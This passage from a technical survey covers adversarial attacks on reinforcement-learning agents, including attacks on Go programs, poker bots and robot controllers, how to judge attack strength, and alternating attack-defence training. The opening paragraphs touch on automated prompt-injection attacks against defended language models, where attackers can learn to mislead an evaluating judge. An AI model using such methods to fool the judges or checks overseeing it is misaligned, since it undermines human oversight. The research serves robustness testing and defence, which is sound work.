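An attacker maximises the judge's score, which may not match what the tester cares about. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments with the StruQ defence, the attacker was scored on how likely the victim was to produce a phrase, and it could choose both the phrase and the text around it. It scored highly just by repeating a string many times, because language models tend to continue repetitions, but this revealed nothing about the defence.

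When a language model judges whether an output is harmful, an attacker can similarly learn to write texts that mislead the judge instead of the victim. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

A program that checks what the victim did is harder to fool, but it usually returns only success or failure, so the reward is sparse again. One compromise is to train with a graded judge and measure the final success rate with a strict check. Chen and colleagues do this by training on a language model's comparisons and reporting the results of AgentDojo's own checks. An attacker that had learned only to score well in those comparisons would have a reported success rate near zero.

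## What does the attacker's result say about the victim's worst case?

In You Shall Not Pass, the trained blocker stopped the runner in 86% of games. The runner's worst case is therefore at least that bad, but a better attacker might stop it in, say, 95%. If the blocker had learned nothing, the runner could still have been just as vulnerable, because the attacker's training might have been at fault.

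### A lower bound on exploitability

In a zero-sum game, the victim's worst case is its *exploitability*. Let $u_\alpha(\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu)$ be the attacker's average result against the victim, and $v_\alpha$ the attacker's average result when both sides play as well as possible. The victim's exploitability is

$$E(\pi_\nu) = \max_{\pi_\alpha} u_\alpha(\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu) - v_\alpha .$$

For the matching-pennies victim that shows heads 60% of the time, this is 0.2 a round. The maximum covers every possible attacker, so no trained attacker $\hat\pi_\alpha$ can exceed it:

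$$u_\alpha(\hat\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu) - v_\alpha \le E(\pi_\nu).$$

An attacker that has learned to show heads 80% of the time gains 0.12 a round, which is a valid lower bound on the victim's exploitability but is below the true value. An attacker that always shows tails loses 0.2 a round, which is useless as a bound because exploitability is never negative.

The same reasoning applies to a robot under a perturbation budget. The failure rate that a trained attacker causes is a lower bound on the highest rate any permitted attacker could cause. However, the failure rate has no counterpart to $v_\alpha$, so it includes falls that no controller could have prevented.

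The bound holds for the attacker's true average, which a sample of games can overstate. If ten attackers each win 50% of games in the long run and each plays 100 games, the best of them will typically have won about 58%. A tester who picks the best of several attackers therefore needs to run it again on fresh games to estimate its true average.

### How close a trained attacker gets

Measuring how loose the bound is requires attacking victims whose exact exploitability is known. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) does this with an attacker that combines a trained network with Monte Carlo tree search. As in the attack on KataGo, the search uses the frozen victim's policy to choose the victim's moves.

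In card games, the attacker cannot see the victim's cards, but it can work out how likely each hand is from what the victim has done. Suppose strong and weak hands are equally common, and the victim raises with 90% of its strong hands and 30% of its weak ones. After a raise, the probability of a strong hand is $0.9/(0.9+0.3)$, or 75%. The search draws the hidden cards according to these probabilities. Calculating them requires the action probabilities of the victim or of an imitation of it. A poor imitation weakens the attack, but the bound remains valid as long as the final games are against the real victim.

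The researchers first tested the attacker on seven small versions of the card game Goofspiel and the pursuit game Scotland Yard. They trained the victims with an algorithm that gradually approaches a Nash equilibrium, but stopped it early so that some weakness remained. The attacker recovered between 94.9% and 99.9% of the exact figure.

They then turned to two-player limit Texas hold'em, a poker game with about $10^{14}$ decision points, and compared their attacker with *local best response*. This older, poker-specific method looks a short way ahead and assumes that both players will only check or call from then on. The table gives the attackers' winnings in thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand, added over the two seats at the table:

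| Victim | Learned attacker | Local best response | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Always calls | 2,270 | 2,310 | 2,330 |
| Acts at random | 7,960 | 5,690 | 8,800 |

The older method did slightly better against the victim that always calls, because its assumption exactly describes that victim. Against the random victim, it found 65% of the weakness, while the learned attacker found 90%. Each result is a valid lower bound on the victim's weakness, so a tester can run both attackers and keep the higher figure.

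A learned attacker can fall short of the victim's worst case even when the victim is easy to beat. In chess, the attacker got only 90% of the achievable reward against an opponent that moved at random, assuming a perfect attacker would always win.

The gap between an attacker's winnings and the victim's worst case can be much larger with a strong victim. Slumbot is a strong program for no-limit hold'em, where players may bet any amount they have. The learned attacker won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per hand from a reconstruction of it. In earlier research, an attacker called local best response won 763 from the original using 56 bet sizes. When it was forced to check or call through the first two betting rounds, it won 3,763. A true best response cannot gain from having fewer options, so the unrestricted attacker must have been far from a best response. The highest figure, 4,020, came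 from a restricted attacker with even fewer bet sizes. By comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 750.

Timbers and colleagues attacked two Go programs trained by the method of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program for board games. One was a standard version, and the other was modified to learn to estimate the winner differently. The standard version won only 23% of games against the modified one. But the attacker won about 20% of games against the standard version and 40% against the modified one, so the stronger program seemed to be more exploitable.

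The researchers then trained the attacker on a curriculum, starting against a victim that searched with one simulation per move and moving through six further stages up to the full 800. The attacker's win rate rose to around 90%, so the first tests had missed most of the weakness. This also weakens the comparison between the two programs, because 20% and 40% are only lower bounds. Either program could be more exploitable, unless the attacker came equally close to the best response against both.

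### The effort needed to find a weakness

Suppose a strong chess program always plays the same way and loses in one line of play. A best response follows that line and wins every game. A best response to a program that always resigns also wins every game, so the two programs are equally exploitable, although hardly anyone would find the first one's weakness.

Timbers and colleagues therefore also looked at how quickly the attacker learned. In Leduc poker, a very small version of the game, a player that always folds has an exploitability of 1, and a player produced by running the equilibrium algorithm for only seven iterations has an exploitability of 1.01. The attacker took longer to learn to exploit the second player, as expected given that player's more complex strategy.

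This effort tells a developer roughly how much an outsider would need to put in. For example, the passing trick against KataGo took about a hundredth of the computation that the cyclic attack did. But a better method might need less, so the measured effort is an upper limit on what the attack requires. Once someone publishes the weakness, others can also learn the attack without repeating that effort, as Kellin Pelrine did when he learned the cyclic attack from game records.

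### What makes a failed attack credible

An attacker that finds nothing provides no useful lower bound, so the evidence for robustness depends on how likely it was to find a weakness if there was one. One check is to run it on a victim with a known flaw. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, devised such a check for image classifiers:

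1. Take an image and make many altered copies, some well inside the perturbation budget and others exactly at its limit.
2. Keep every layer of the classifier except the last, and train a new last layer to separate the two groups of copies.
3. If it separates them perfectly, each copy at the limit is a successful attack on the original image, so the modified classifier certainly has a flaw.
4. Run the original attack on the modified classifier and see whether it finds one.

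The researchers also give a random search about as many tries as the attack had, to make sure the flaw isn't too easy to find. They applied the test to 13 published defences, and for 11 of them, the attack the developers had used failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences with stronger attacks, and Zimmermann and colleagues showed that the other two could also be broken.

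Shi and colleagues planted a flaw in a walking controller by training it with random pushes only within 45 degrees of the robot's forward–backward axis, which left it vulnerable to pushes from the sides. The first attacker learned to topple the robot by pushing it to one side. After they retrained the controller against those pushes, a second attacker found the weakness on the other side. This is good evidence that the method can find a flaw of that kind, but it could still miss a weakness that requires a long, exact sequence of pushes. A tester could check for this by planting such a weakness, for example by making the robot go limp after ten particular pushes in a row.

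Varying the attacker's budget is another check. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 checklist for attacks on classifiers, recommends raising the budget until the attack always succeeds. If an attacker cannot topple a 50-kg robot with 10,000 newtons, the attacker is faulty. The checklist also advises comparing attacks case by case instead of by their averages. If one attack works from half of the starting positions and another works from the other half, each has a success rate of 50%, but the victim is vulnerable from every starting position.

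*Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) notes that researchers who follow guidelines can still overestimate robustness, and proposes automatic checks for whether the attack's optimisation has gone wrong. A comparable check for an attacker trained with a sparse reward would be to count its successes during training.

Repeating the training with new random seeds also helps. If each run has a 30% chance of finding an existing weakness, one failed run is only weak evidence that there is none, but nine failures in a row would happen only 4% of the time. If the algorithm can't find the weakness at all, more seeds won't help, so the tester also needs to try different methods. Against the half-cheetah, for example, one exploration bonus produced an almost useless attack and another produced an almost perfect one.

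The result also depends on how long the attacker trains. The KataGo attacker learned to beat heavy search only late in its training, so a tester who stopped training earlier would have missed that attack. A report of a negative result should therefore include how long the attacker trained.

The tester has to train a new attacker after every change to the victim. Against the modified KataGo, only a new attacker exposed the cyclic weakness. Shi and colleagues did this for their competition-tested controller. After further training against learned attacks, the controller withstood newly trained attackers in simulation and on the real robot, even when the limit on orientation errors rose from 3 to 5 degrees. This is much better evidence than replaying the old attack would have been, though several seeds and a second method would make it stronger.

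### The smallest disturbance that causes a failure

If two robots both fall every time under pushes of up to 100 newtons, their failure rates don't reveal which is sturdier. A tester can instead look for the smallest budget at which an attacker still succeeds:

$$\epsilon^*(\pi_\nu) = \min\{\epsilon : \text{some attacker with budget } \epsilon \text{ makes the victim fail}\}.$$

If the victim or its environment behaves randomly, the tester also has to specify how often the victim must fail for an attack to count as successful. A trained attacker gives an upper bound on $\epsilon^*$, because a better attacker might succeed with a smaller $\epsilon$. In either measure, a weak attacker makes the victim look safer than it is.

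Shi and colleagues used this measure to compare three walking controllers on several kinds of terrain. The first was trained without random pushes, the second with them, and the third with both random pushes and learned attacks. For each controller, they trained an attacker under a varying push limit that it could observe. They then lowered the limit until the robot stayed up. The second controller withstood stronger pushes than the first, and the third withstood the strongest.

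Showing the attacker its limit matters because the best weak attack may differ from a scaled-down strong one. The real-robot test described earlier included only a scaled-down attack.

The comparison also helps distinguish avoidable falls from those that no controller could prevent. If one controller survives pushes that topple another on the same robot, the second controller's falls were avoidable.

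A single number is harder to define when an attack combines forces, commands and sensor errors, because halving one limit may not be equivalent to halving another. The tester can fix the ratios between the limits and scale them together, but the ranking of two controllers may then depend on the ratios chosen.

### What random trials measure

Random testing estimates how often a victim fails under a chosen distribution of conditions. The ANYmal robot did not fall in any of the 1,000 random push trials, so its failure rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, because $(1-0.003)^{1000}$ is about 5%. That limit applies only to pushes drawn from the same distribution, not to a sequence an attacker learned.

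Random testing also takes a great many trials when even rare failures are unacceptable. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a car company that can tolerate at most one crash per 100 million miles. To be 95% confident of meeting that limit, it would have to drive about 300 million miles without a crash. Their failure predictor needs far fewer trials. If the predictor is inaccurate, the estimated failure rate becomes less precise, but it remains correct on average as long as every condition that can cause a failure has some chance of being selected. A trained attacker's result has no such guarantee, because poor training always makes the victim look safer.

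Testing tools don't necessarily include a trained attacker. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source program that lets testers change a simulated environment or a victim's observations at every step. In its main demonstration, a trained policy has to land a spacecraft after an initial push. The demonstration used random search, evolutionary search and fuzz search, which repeatedly alters inputs that have already exposed weaknesses. The three methods found failures in different parts of the range of pushes, so a tester who had used only one would have missed some of them.

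In another demonstration, Gross and colleagues looked for failures that the difficulty of the task cannot explain. The victim balances a pole on a moving cart. They searched for cases where it succeeds from one starting position but fails from an easier one, with the pole closer to vertical, and found more than 100.

The tool's adversarial demonstration uses the fast gradient sign method at each step, so it is short-sighted in the way described earlier. None of the demonstrations trains an attacker on its long-run return. A user could add such an attacker, since the tool gives access to every step, but the tool cannot yet run tests in parallel, so training over millions of steps would be slower.

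## Can attack and defence be trained in turn as two single-agent tasks?

A developer who has trained an attacker usually wants to repair the weakness it found. The reduction from two players to one helps here too, because freezing the attacker leaves the victim as the only learner. The developer can therefore alternate:

1. Train the victim and freeze it.
2. Train an attacker against the frozen victim, then freeze the attacker.
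3. Train the victim further, with the frozen attacker as part of its environment.
4. Freeze the victim again and train a new attacker against it.

Steps 3 and 4 can repeat for as many rounds as the computing budget allows. Only one side learns at a time, so an ordinary single-agent algorithm such as PPO can handle every step.

The robot from the earlier example shows why step 4 matters. It takes a wide step 60% of the time, and an attacker that always pushes has an expected discounted reward of 0.543. Suppose the developer freezes this attacker and retrains the robot, rewarding it only for staying upright. Wide steps are safer both when the robot is steady and when it is off balance, so it learns to take only wide steps. A push now unbalances it with probability 0.1, a second push topples it with probability 0.3, and the attacker's value drops to 0.203. But a new attacker would trip the robot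 instead, which doesn't depend on the width of the step and still has a value of 0.345. The retraining helped, since 0.345 is less than 0.543, but testing against only the old attacker would make the robot look safer than it is.

### A victim that cannot trust its readings

In this example the robot knows whether it is off balance, so its retraining is an ordinary MDP. The same is true of a runner that retrains against a frozen blocker, as long as both see the full state of the game. It is no longer true when the attacker falsifies what the victim observes, which leaves the victim with the partially observed problem mentioned earlier. In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues model the frozen attacker $\nu$ as a faulty sensor:

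$$O(\hat s \mid s) = \nu(\hat s \mid s).$$

Here $O$ is the probability that the victim observes $\hat s$ when the true state is $s$. Because the attacker is frozen, these probabilities don't change while the victim trains, and there is still only one learner.

The victim's best policy now generally needs a memory. Suppose a robot in a corridor has to turn in cell 3, and the attacker reports cell 4 whether the robot is in cell 3 or cell 5. If the robot's policy uses only the latest reading, it must do the same thing in both cells, but a robot that remembers starting in cell 1 and moving two cells forward can work out that it is in cell 3.

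Zhang and colleagues tested this on the small grid where an attacker had repeatedly driven the victim into a trap. They used a planning program for partially observable problems to find a policy with eight internal memory states, which almost eliminated the attacker's effect. Such programs only work on small problems, so for simulated robots they used an LSTM, which learns what to remember.

### One round of repair

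Gleave and colleagues ran one round in You Shall Not Pass. They trained the runner further against the frozen blocker that won by lying on the ground. That blocker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%, but the runner forgot how to play against the ordinary blocker. In a second version, they picked one of the two blockers at random for each episode. The runner then resisted the frozen blocker about as well and forgot less, but the ordinary blocker still won 57% of games, up from 48% before the extra training.

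Gleave and colleagues then trained a new attacker against each repaired runner. Both won at least as often as the first attacker had, so the repairs did not make the runner lose less often to a newly trained attacker. The new attackers also lay on the ground, but they tripped the runner, whereas the first had made it fall without contact. They also beat the original runner, so it had probably been vulnerable to tripping from the start, and the first attacker had found a different weakness. Gleave and colleagues found the change somewhat encouraging, because the attacker now had to use its body and could no longer win just by confusing the runner.

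Shi and colleagues had a better result with their competition-tested walking controller. They resumed its training from the finished networks and kept the reward unchanged. With a probability of 5%, the learned attacker replaced the random disturbances used in the original training. Its attacks combined commands, orientation errors and forces. The researchers kept the probability low because the attacker topples the robot so easily that frequent attacks can make it overcautious.

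New attackers failed against the repaired controller, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The repair hardly affected normal walking. Shi and colleagues compared the controller before and after the repair on flat ground, rough ground, stairs and scattered stones. The average joint torque changed by at most 1.8 newton-metres, and the average error in tracking the commanded speed by at most 0.008 metres per second.

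The physical robot also kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original controller had quickly lost it. Shi and colleagues give no success rates for these demonstrations, but the results suggest that the new controller learned something more general than how to withstand one attacker.

One round of retraining protected the simpler controller less well. Shi and colleagues first let the attacker push forwards, backwards and to one side only, and retrained the controller against it. A new attacker that could push to both sides toppled the robot again, mostly by pushing to the side the first attacker could not. In the experiment described earlier, where they had planted a weakness to sideways pushes, a second round of retraining made the controller more resistant on both sides.

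### Taking turns after every batch

In these experiments, each side trained for a long time before the other took over. Zhang and colleagues' method, ATLA ("alternating training with learned adversaries"), switches much more often. The victim collects one batch of experience against the frozen attacker and updates its network. The attacker then does the same against the frozen victim, and the cycle repeats. Neither side finishes learning a best response to the other, but the victim trains against an attacker that keeps adapting to it.

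The frequent switching takes more experience. On three of the four running robots, Zhang and colleagues trained for 5 million steps instead of the usual 2 million. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) criticises earlier alternating methods for needing twice as many training steps and for working only with algorithms like PPO that learn only from fresh data.

Zhang and colleagues tested the victims unusually thoroughly. They trained each type of victim 21 times, picked the one with median robustness, and attacked it in six ways. One of these was to train 100 to 200 new SA-RL attackers with different settings. The table shows the victim's average reward under the most damaging attack. The smoothness penalty is a separate defence that trains the victim's network to change its action less when a permitted false reading replaces the true one.

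| Robot | Ordinary training | Ordinary training with memory | Smoothness penalty, no memory | ATLA with memory | ATLA with memory and smoothness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 784 | 1,076 | 1,224 | 1,772 |
| Walker | 1,086 | 1,259 | 2,908 | 3,219 | 3,239 |
| Half-cheetah | −660 | −886 | 3,028 | 2,485 | 4,806 |
| Ant | −872 | −513 | 2,511 | 716 | 3,765 |

Memory alone barely helped, and made the half-cheetah slightly worse. ATLA with memory improved every robot greatly, but the smoothness penalty alone did better on the half-cheetah and the ant. Combining ATLA, memory and the penalty worked best on all four robots. Without any attack, the walker, half-cheetah and ant trained this way earned 6% to 14% less than ordinarily trained ones, and the hopper earned slightly more.

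These rewards are still only upper limits on what the victims would earn under the best possible attack. Zheng and colleagues later reported that IMAP, their attack with exploration bonuses, also defeats victims trained with ATLA, with or without the smoothness penalty. They also found that a defence can stop an attacker trained with one bonus but fail against an attacker trained with another. In one of their examples, a walker trained with a different defence, WocaR, had learned to lower its body for stability. An SA-RL attacker could neither topple it nor slow it down, but an IMAP attacker made it lean forward and fall.

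### Nine rounds of Go

The longest series of attacks and repairs is in Go, and part of it happened in public between KataGo's developers and the researchers who attacked it. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's training games started from positions typical of the cyclic attack, and this share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped being a threat, but new attackers kept succeeding.

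Tseng and colleagues trained two such attackers against KataGo's December 2023 network. One used a variant of the cyclic attack. The other found a new one, the *gift attack*, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to its training. Against the May 2024 network, the cyclic attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker lost all of its roughly 200 games. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older cyclic attacker for another 293 GPU-days, about 0.7% of the computation used to train the network, and it won most of its games.

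They also alternated attack and defence training themselves for nine rounds. In each defence phase, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest frozen attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength. In each attack phase, the attacker trained against the new frozen KataGo. When searching with 256 visits per move, the retrained networks quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the attacker they had trained on. They also kept beating all earlier attackers, probably because the training data still included games from every previous round.

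The table gives the results of new attacks on both lines of defended networks. The last column includes the training of any earlier attacker that the new one started from.

| Victim | Attacker | Victim's visits per move | Attacker's wins | Attacker's compute as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
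| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained | 512 | 81% | 5% |

The separately trained attacker in the last row is the fairest test of the nine rounds. Tseng and colleagues started it from an early network that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, and it never played any of the intermediate victims. It still found a cyclic attack, but won only 4% of games when the victim searched with 4,096 visits. The original, undefended KataGo lost 97% of games to its attacker at the same number of visits, so the defence made attacks harder.

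It also seems to have somewhat weakened the network's ordinary play. With equal search, the undefended network beat the ninth-round network in 66% of games.

All nine attackers still captured a ring of stones. They differed in the size and position of the ring, and above all in the shape of the small group inside it. People find these variants about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had to learn each one almost separately.

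### Why one repair held and others did not

The repaired walking controller is the exception among these results, and the studies only partly explain why.

One possible reason, still a conjecture, is that a smaller action space for the attacker leaves fewer attacks for the victim to learn to resist. Shi and colleagues' attacker could change only commands, orientation estimates and forces on the feet, all within tight limits. A Go player can choose from up to 361 points each move, and a humanoid blocker can use its whole body. ATLA's results partly fit this idea. With memory but no smoothness penalty, the ant, which observes 111 numbers, kept only 13% of its normal reward under attack, while the walker, which observes 17, kept 82%. But the hopper observes just 11 and kept only 35%, and the robots also differ in body and perturbation budget. Gleave and colleagues compared how easily humanoids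 and ants can be attacked, but not how long their repairs last. The simpler walking controller is a counterexample, because its attacker chose only two numbers per step and still succeeded after the repair.

A tight attack budget may also make a complete defence possible. A controller can probably learn to tolerate every orientation error of up to 5 degrees, whereas no runner may be able to avoid every blocker that tries to trip it. However, the repaired controller has been shown to work only within the limits of the test. When Shi and colleagues retrained another controller against learned pushes, it withstood stronger pushes than before, but a new attacker still toppled it with enough force. None of the studies compared repairs of the same victim under tight and loose limits.

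The starting point also differed, because even before its repair the competition-tested controller withstood every attack that used forces, commands or orientation errors alone. It may have had so few weaknesses left that a single round could cover them. This explanation is plausible, but Shi and colleagues did not test it.

The runner and the walking controller each had only one round, so the number of rounds cannot explain why they fared so differently. Tseng and colleagues did test more rounds, and nine were not enough. In ATLA, where each side trains for thousands of times less before switching, robustness generally grew during training. Under one strong attack, the ant's reward rose from 216 a fifth of the way through training to 4,136 at the end. The hopper's reached 3,181 and then fell to 2,244, so further training doesn't always help. Alternation can also cycle, with each side abandoning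 an old strategy that later becomes useful again, although keeping the old games seems to have prevented KataGo from forgetting earlier attacks.

More rounds also take a lot of computation. In the nine-round experiment, the attack phases took 18 times as much computation as the defence phases. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for attack methods that need less computation, so that a victim could train against a much larger collection of attacks. They hope that a large enough collection might eventually cover the whole family of attacks, but this is untested.

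The researchers tested whether KataGo's convolutional network was the cause. Such a network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, so it might misjudge large rings. They trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It still lost 78% of games to a retrained cyclic attacker at 65,536 visits, so the convolutional design is not the cause. They now suspect self-play, in which a program's opponent shares its blind spots, but they have not tested this.

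The evidence is clearest on the strength of the renewed attack. In the nine-round experiment, the fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did rather poorly against the victims they had trained on. A developer who stopped there might have concluded that the defence was working. But the ninth attacker, which trained for longer, beat all of those victims even when they searched heavily. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training and that their victims were no more robust than the last one. IMAP's success against victims trained with ATLA also suggests that a stronger attack can beat victims that seemed robust. Shi and colleagues attacked their controller with the same method before and after the repair, and don't say how many new attackers they trained. A different method, or a few hundred attackers as Zhang and colleagues used, might still topple it.

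## When is a two-agent formulation needed?

In the alternating schemes for attack and defence, only one side learns at a time, so each step is a single-agent problem. But solving every step well doesn't ensure that the final victim is robust against attackers it wasn't trained against. The single-agent treatment also requires a fixed opponent, so it fails if the victim adapts during the attack or both sides learn at once.

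### One opponent or all of them

Let $u(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha)$ be the victim's average result against an attacker. Retraining the victim against a frozen attacker $\bar\pi_\alpha$ solves

$$\max_{\pi_\nu} u(\pi_\nu, \bar\pi_\alpha).$$

A developer who wants a victim that does well against every attacker faces a *max-min* problem instead:

$$\max_{\pi_\nu} \min_{\pi_\alpha} u(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha).$$

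For a fixed victim, finding the inner minimum means attacking a frozen policy. The best attacker can change when the victim changes, so no single frozen attacker can replace the inner minimum.

Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. If the frozen attacker always plays rock, the victim's best response is to always play paper, which scores 1 a round. But this victim loses every round to an attacker that always plays scissors, so its worst case is −1. The max-min solution is to pick each move at random with probability 1/3, which averages 0 against every attacker. The victim then scores less against the rock player than it would with paper, but no attacker can bring its average below 0.

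The victim has to randomise to get this protection, although an attacker never needs to randomise against a frozen victim. If both sides had to commit to one move, whoever committed first would always lose. When both may randomise, the value is 0 regardless of who commits first.

### Best responses that go in circles

Suppose the victim starts with rock in rock-paper-scissors and the two sides take turns finding a best response. The attacker chooses paper, the victim scissors, the attacker rock, the victim paper, the attacker scissors and the victim rock again, which restarts the cycle. Each side solved its single-agent problem exactly, so better training would not stop the cycle.

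In *fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player instead responds to the average of everything its opponent has played so far. Let both players start with rock and switch moves whenever two responses are equally good. Paper is the best response to one rock, and it is still the best response to one rock and one paper. After one rock and two papers, scissors does equally well, so both players switch to it. They play scissors three times, then rock three times, then paper three times, and so on. The shares gradually even out:

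| Rounds played | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| 15 | 27% | 33% | 40% |
| 300 | 33.3% | 33.7% | 33.0% |

Only the averages approach one third. The moves keep cycling, and an opponent that knew the pattern could beat every move. A developer who uses this method therefore has to keep the old policies and pick one at random for each game, because the latest policy alone is no less exploitable than before.

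These averages approach an equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game. *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a related result for players who learn from noisy observations of their payoffs. Their average play also converges, provided the equilibrium gives every action some probability, as it does in rock-paper-scissors.

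### When both sides learn at once

In the earlier robot example, a push unbalanced the robot with probability 0.3 because the robot took wide steps 60% of the time. Suppose the robot learns to take wide steps 90% of the time while the attacker is still collecting data. The probability falls to $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.15$, half of what the attacker would estimate from its earlier data. The physics and the push are the same, but the attacker's transition function $T_\alpha$ now changes from one training round to the next, which is called *non-stationarity*. PPO copes with this to some extent because it discards its data after each round, while methods that reuse old data are more likely to learn from behavior the victim has since changed. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that many algorithms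 lose their convergence guarantees when each learner treats the others as part of its environment.

Two learners can fail to settle even with perfect information about which way to move. Martin and Sandholm (2023), in *ApproxED*, use a game in which one player picks a number $x$ to raise the product $xy$, and the other picks $y$ to lower it. The only equilibrium is at $x = y = 0$. If both follow their gradients at the same time with step size $\eta$, then

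$$x' = x + \eta y, \qquad y' = y - \eta x, \qquad x'^2 + y'^2 = (1 + \eta^2)(x^2 + y^2).$$

The players circle the equilibrium and drift outwards. With $\eta = 0.1$, they are 64% further from it after 100 steps. Whenever $x$ changes sign, the best $y$ jumps to the other extreme, and the second player has to relearn its response. Martin and Sandholm propose storing responses instead, either in a network that takes the opponent's strategy as input or as a collection of candidate responses.

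Another remedy is to make one side learn much more slowly. In *Independent Policy Gradient Methods For Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021) prove that two policy-gradient learners in a zero-sum game converge to a max-min equilibrium if their learning rates follow this two-timescale rule. They also show that the rule is necessary. The slow player barely changes while the fast player learns, so this kind of joint training comes close to the single-agent case.

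A victim that adapts only through its memory still has a fixed policy, so it does not require a two-agent model. If the victim updates its parameters during the attack, however, training an attacker against an earlier version measures only how weak that version was.

### Training a robot and its attacker together

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto et al., 2017) applied the max-min objective to simulated robots to prepare a controller for differences between the simulator and the real world, which it treated as extra forces on the robot. The attacker could apply forces to a one-legged hopper's foot, for example, or to a half-cheetah's trunk and feet. Its reward was the negative of the robot's.

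The method, usually called RARL, trains the robot and the attacker in turn, so each phase is an ordinary single-agent problem even though the objective involves two players. Pinto and colleagues kept retraining the attacker because a robot that always faced the same attacker could overfit to it.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 controllers per task from different random starts. Without any disturbance, the best half-cheetah earned a reward of 5,444 with RARL and 5,093 with ordinary training, and the best two-legged walker earned 5,854 and 5,418. The best hoppers and swimmers did about equally well with either method. The RARL controllers performed better under changes in mass and friction. To test the controllers under attack, the researchers froze each one and trained a new attacker against it, and the RARL controllers again did better.

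But joint training is harder to get right. Very strong forces made learning unstable, and a strong enough attacker can always stop the robot, which then has nothing to learn from. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) reports that later research found RARL can be unstable even in simple control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. With neural networks, the objective also has no simple bowl or saddle shape for the two learners to follow, and *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) warns that finding the equilibrium can then be prohibitively hard. *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that the second agent also gives the developer more reward functions and parameters to tune.

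### Several attackers instead of one

Alternating training between a robot and a single attacker can leave the robot badly prepared, even if the attacker keeps learning. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) illustrates this with a robot that walks east while an attacker controls a wind from the north or south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to push back northwards. It then pushes itself off course when the wind stops, and a south wind pushes it even further. An attacker that picks a direction at random at every step doesn't help much, because the gusts mostly cancel out. The robot would have to train against winds that blow steadily from one side for a whole episode, without knowing in advance which side.

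Vinitsky and colleagues therefore train the robot against a population of attackers and pick one at random for each episode. If $h(\theta, \phi_i)$ is the score of a robot with parameters $\theta$ against attacker $i$, the objective is

$$\max_\theta\ \min_{\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n}\ \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n h(\theta, \phi_i).$$

In theory, adding attackers does not change the robot's worst-case score. With the robot's parameters fixed, every attacker minimises the same score, so the average of their $n$ minima equals the minimum for a single attacker. The benefit has to come from training, where attackers with different random initialisations settle on different attacks. Vinitsky and colleagues say they have no compelling theory of why the method works, but suggest that the population may approximate a randomised equilibrium or may simply be more likely to include one strong attacker.

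They first tested the hoppers against attackers from other training runs. A hopper that had trained with one attacker did well against that attacker but very badly against the others, while hoppers that had trained with three did well against nearly all of them. This is good evidence that hoppers overfit to a single attacker, but weaker evidence that training with several attackers made them robust, because the attackers from other runs had trained against different hoppers.

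They then measured the robots' average reward in eight conditions with altered friction:

| Robot | No attacker | One attacker | Three attackers | Five attackers | Random mass and friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Going from one attacker to three raised the hopper's reward by 75%, but the half-cheetah's by only 7% and the ant's by 2%. Beyond roughly three attackers, the hopper's results began to decline, possibly because each attacker then got a smaller share of the fixed training budget. Training without attackers, but with randomly varied mass and friction, worked best for the hopper and the ant and worst for the half-cheetah, which learned to favour low-friction conditions at the expense of the rest.

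A population can also grow one generation at a time. In *Learning Agile Locomotion via Adversarial Training*, Tang, Tan and Harada (2020) trained a simulated four-legged robot to chase small robots that tried to escape. The first target stood still. In each generation, the chaser trained against a random sample of the targets kept so far, and was then frozen while several new targets learned to escape it. A chaser that trains only against the latest target may learn to lean right to counter a dodge to the right, which the next target can exploit by dodging left. Keeping the old targets prevents the chaser from forgetting how to counter the earlier dodge. When the researchers trained both sides at the same time with two established multi-agent algorithms, neither algorithm learned the task.

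### Building a game solution from single-agent steps

Lanctot and colleagues bring these ideas together in *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO). The method keeps a collection of policies for each player and repeats these steps:

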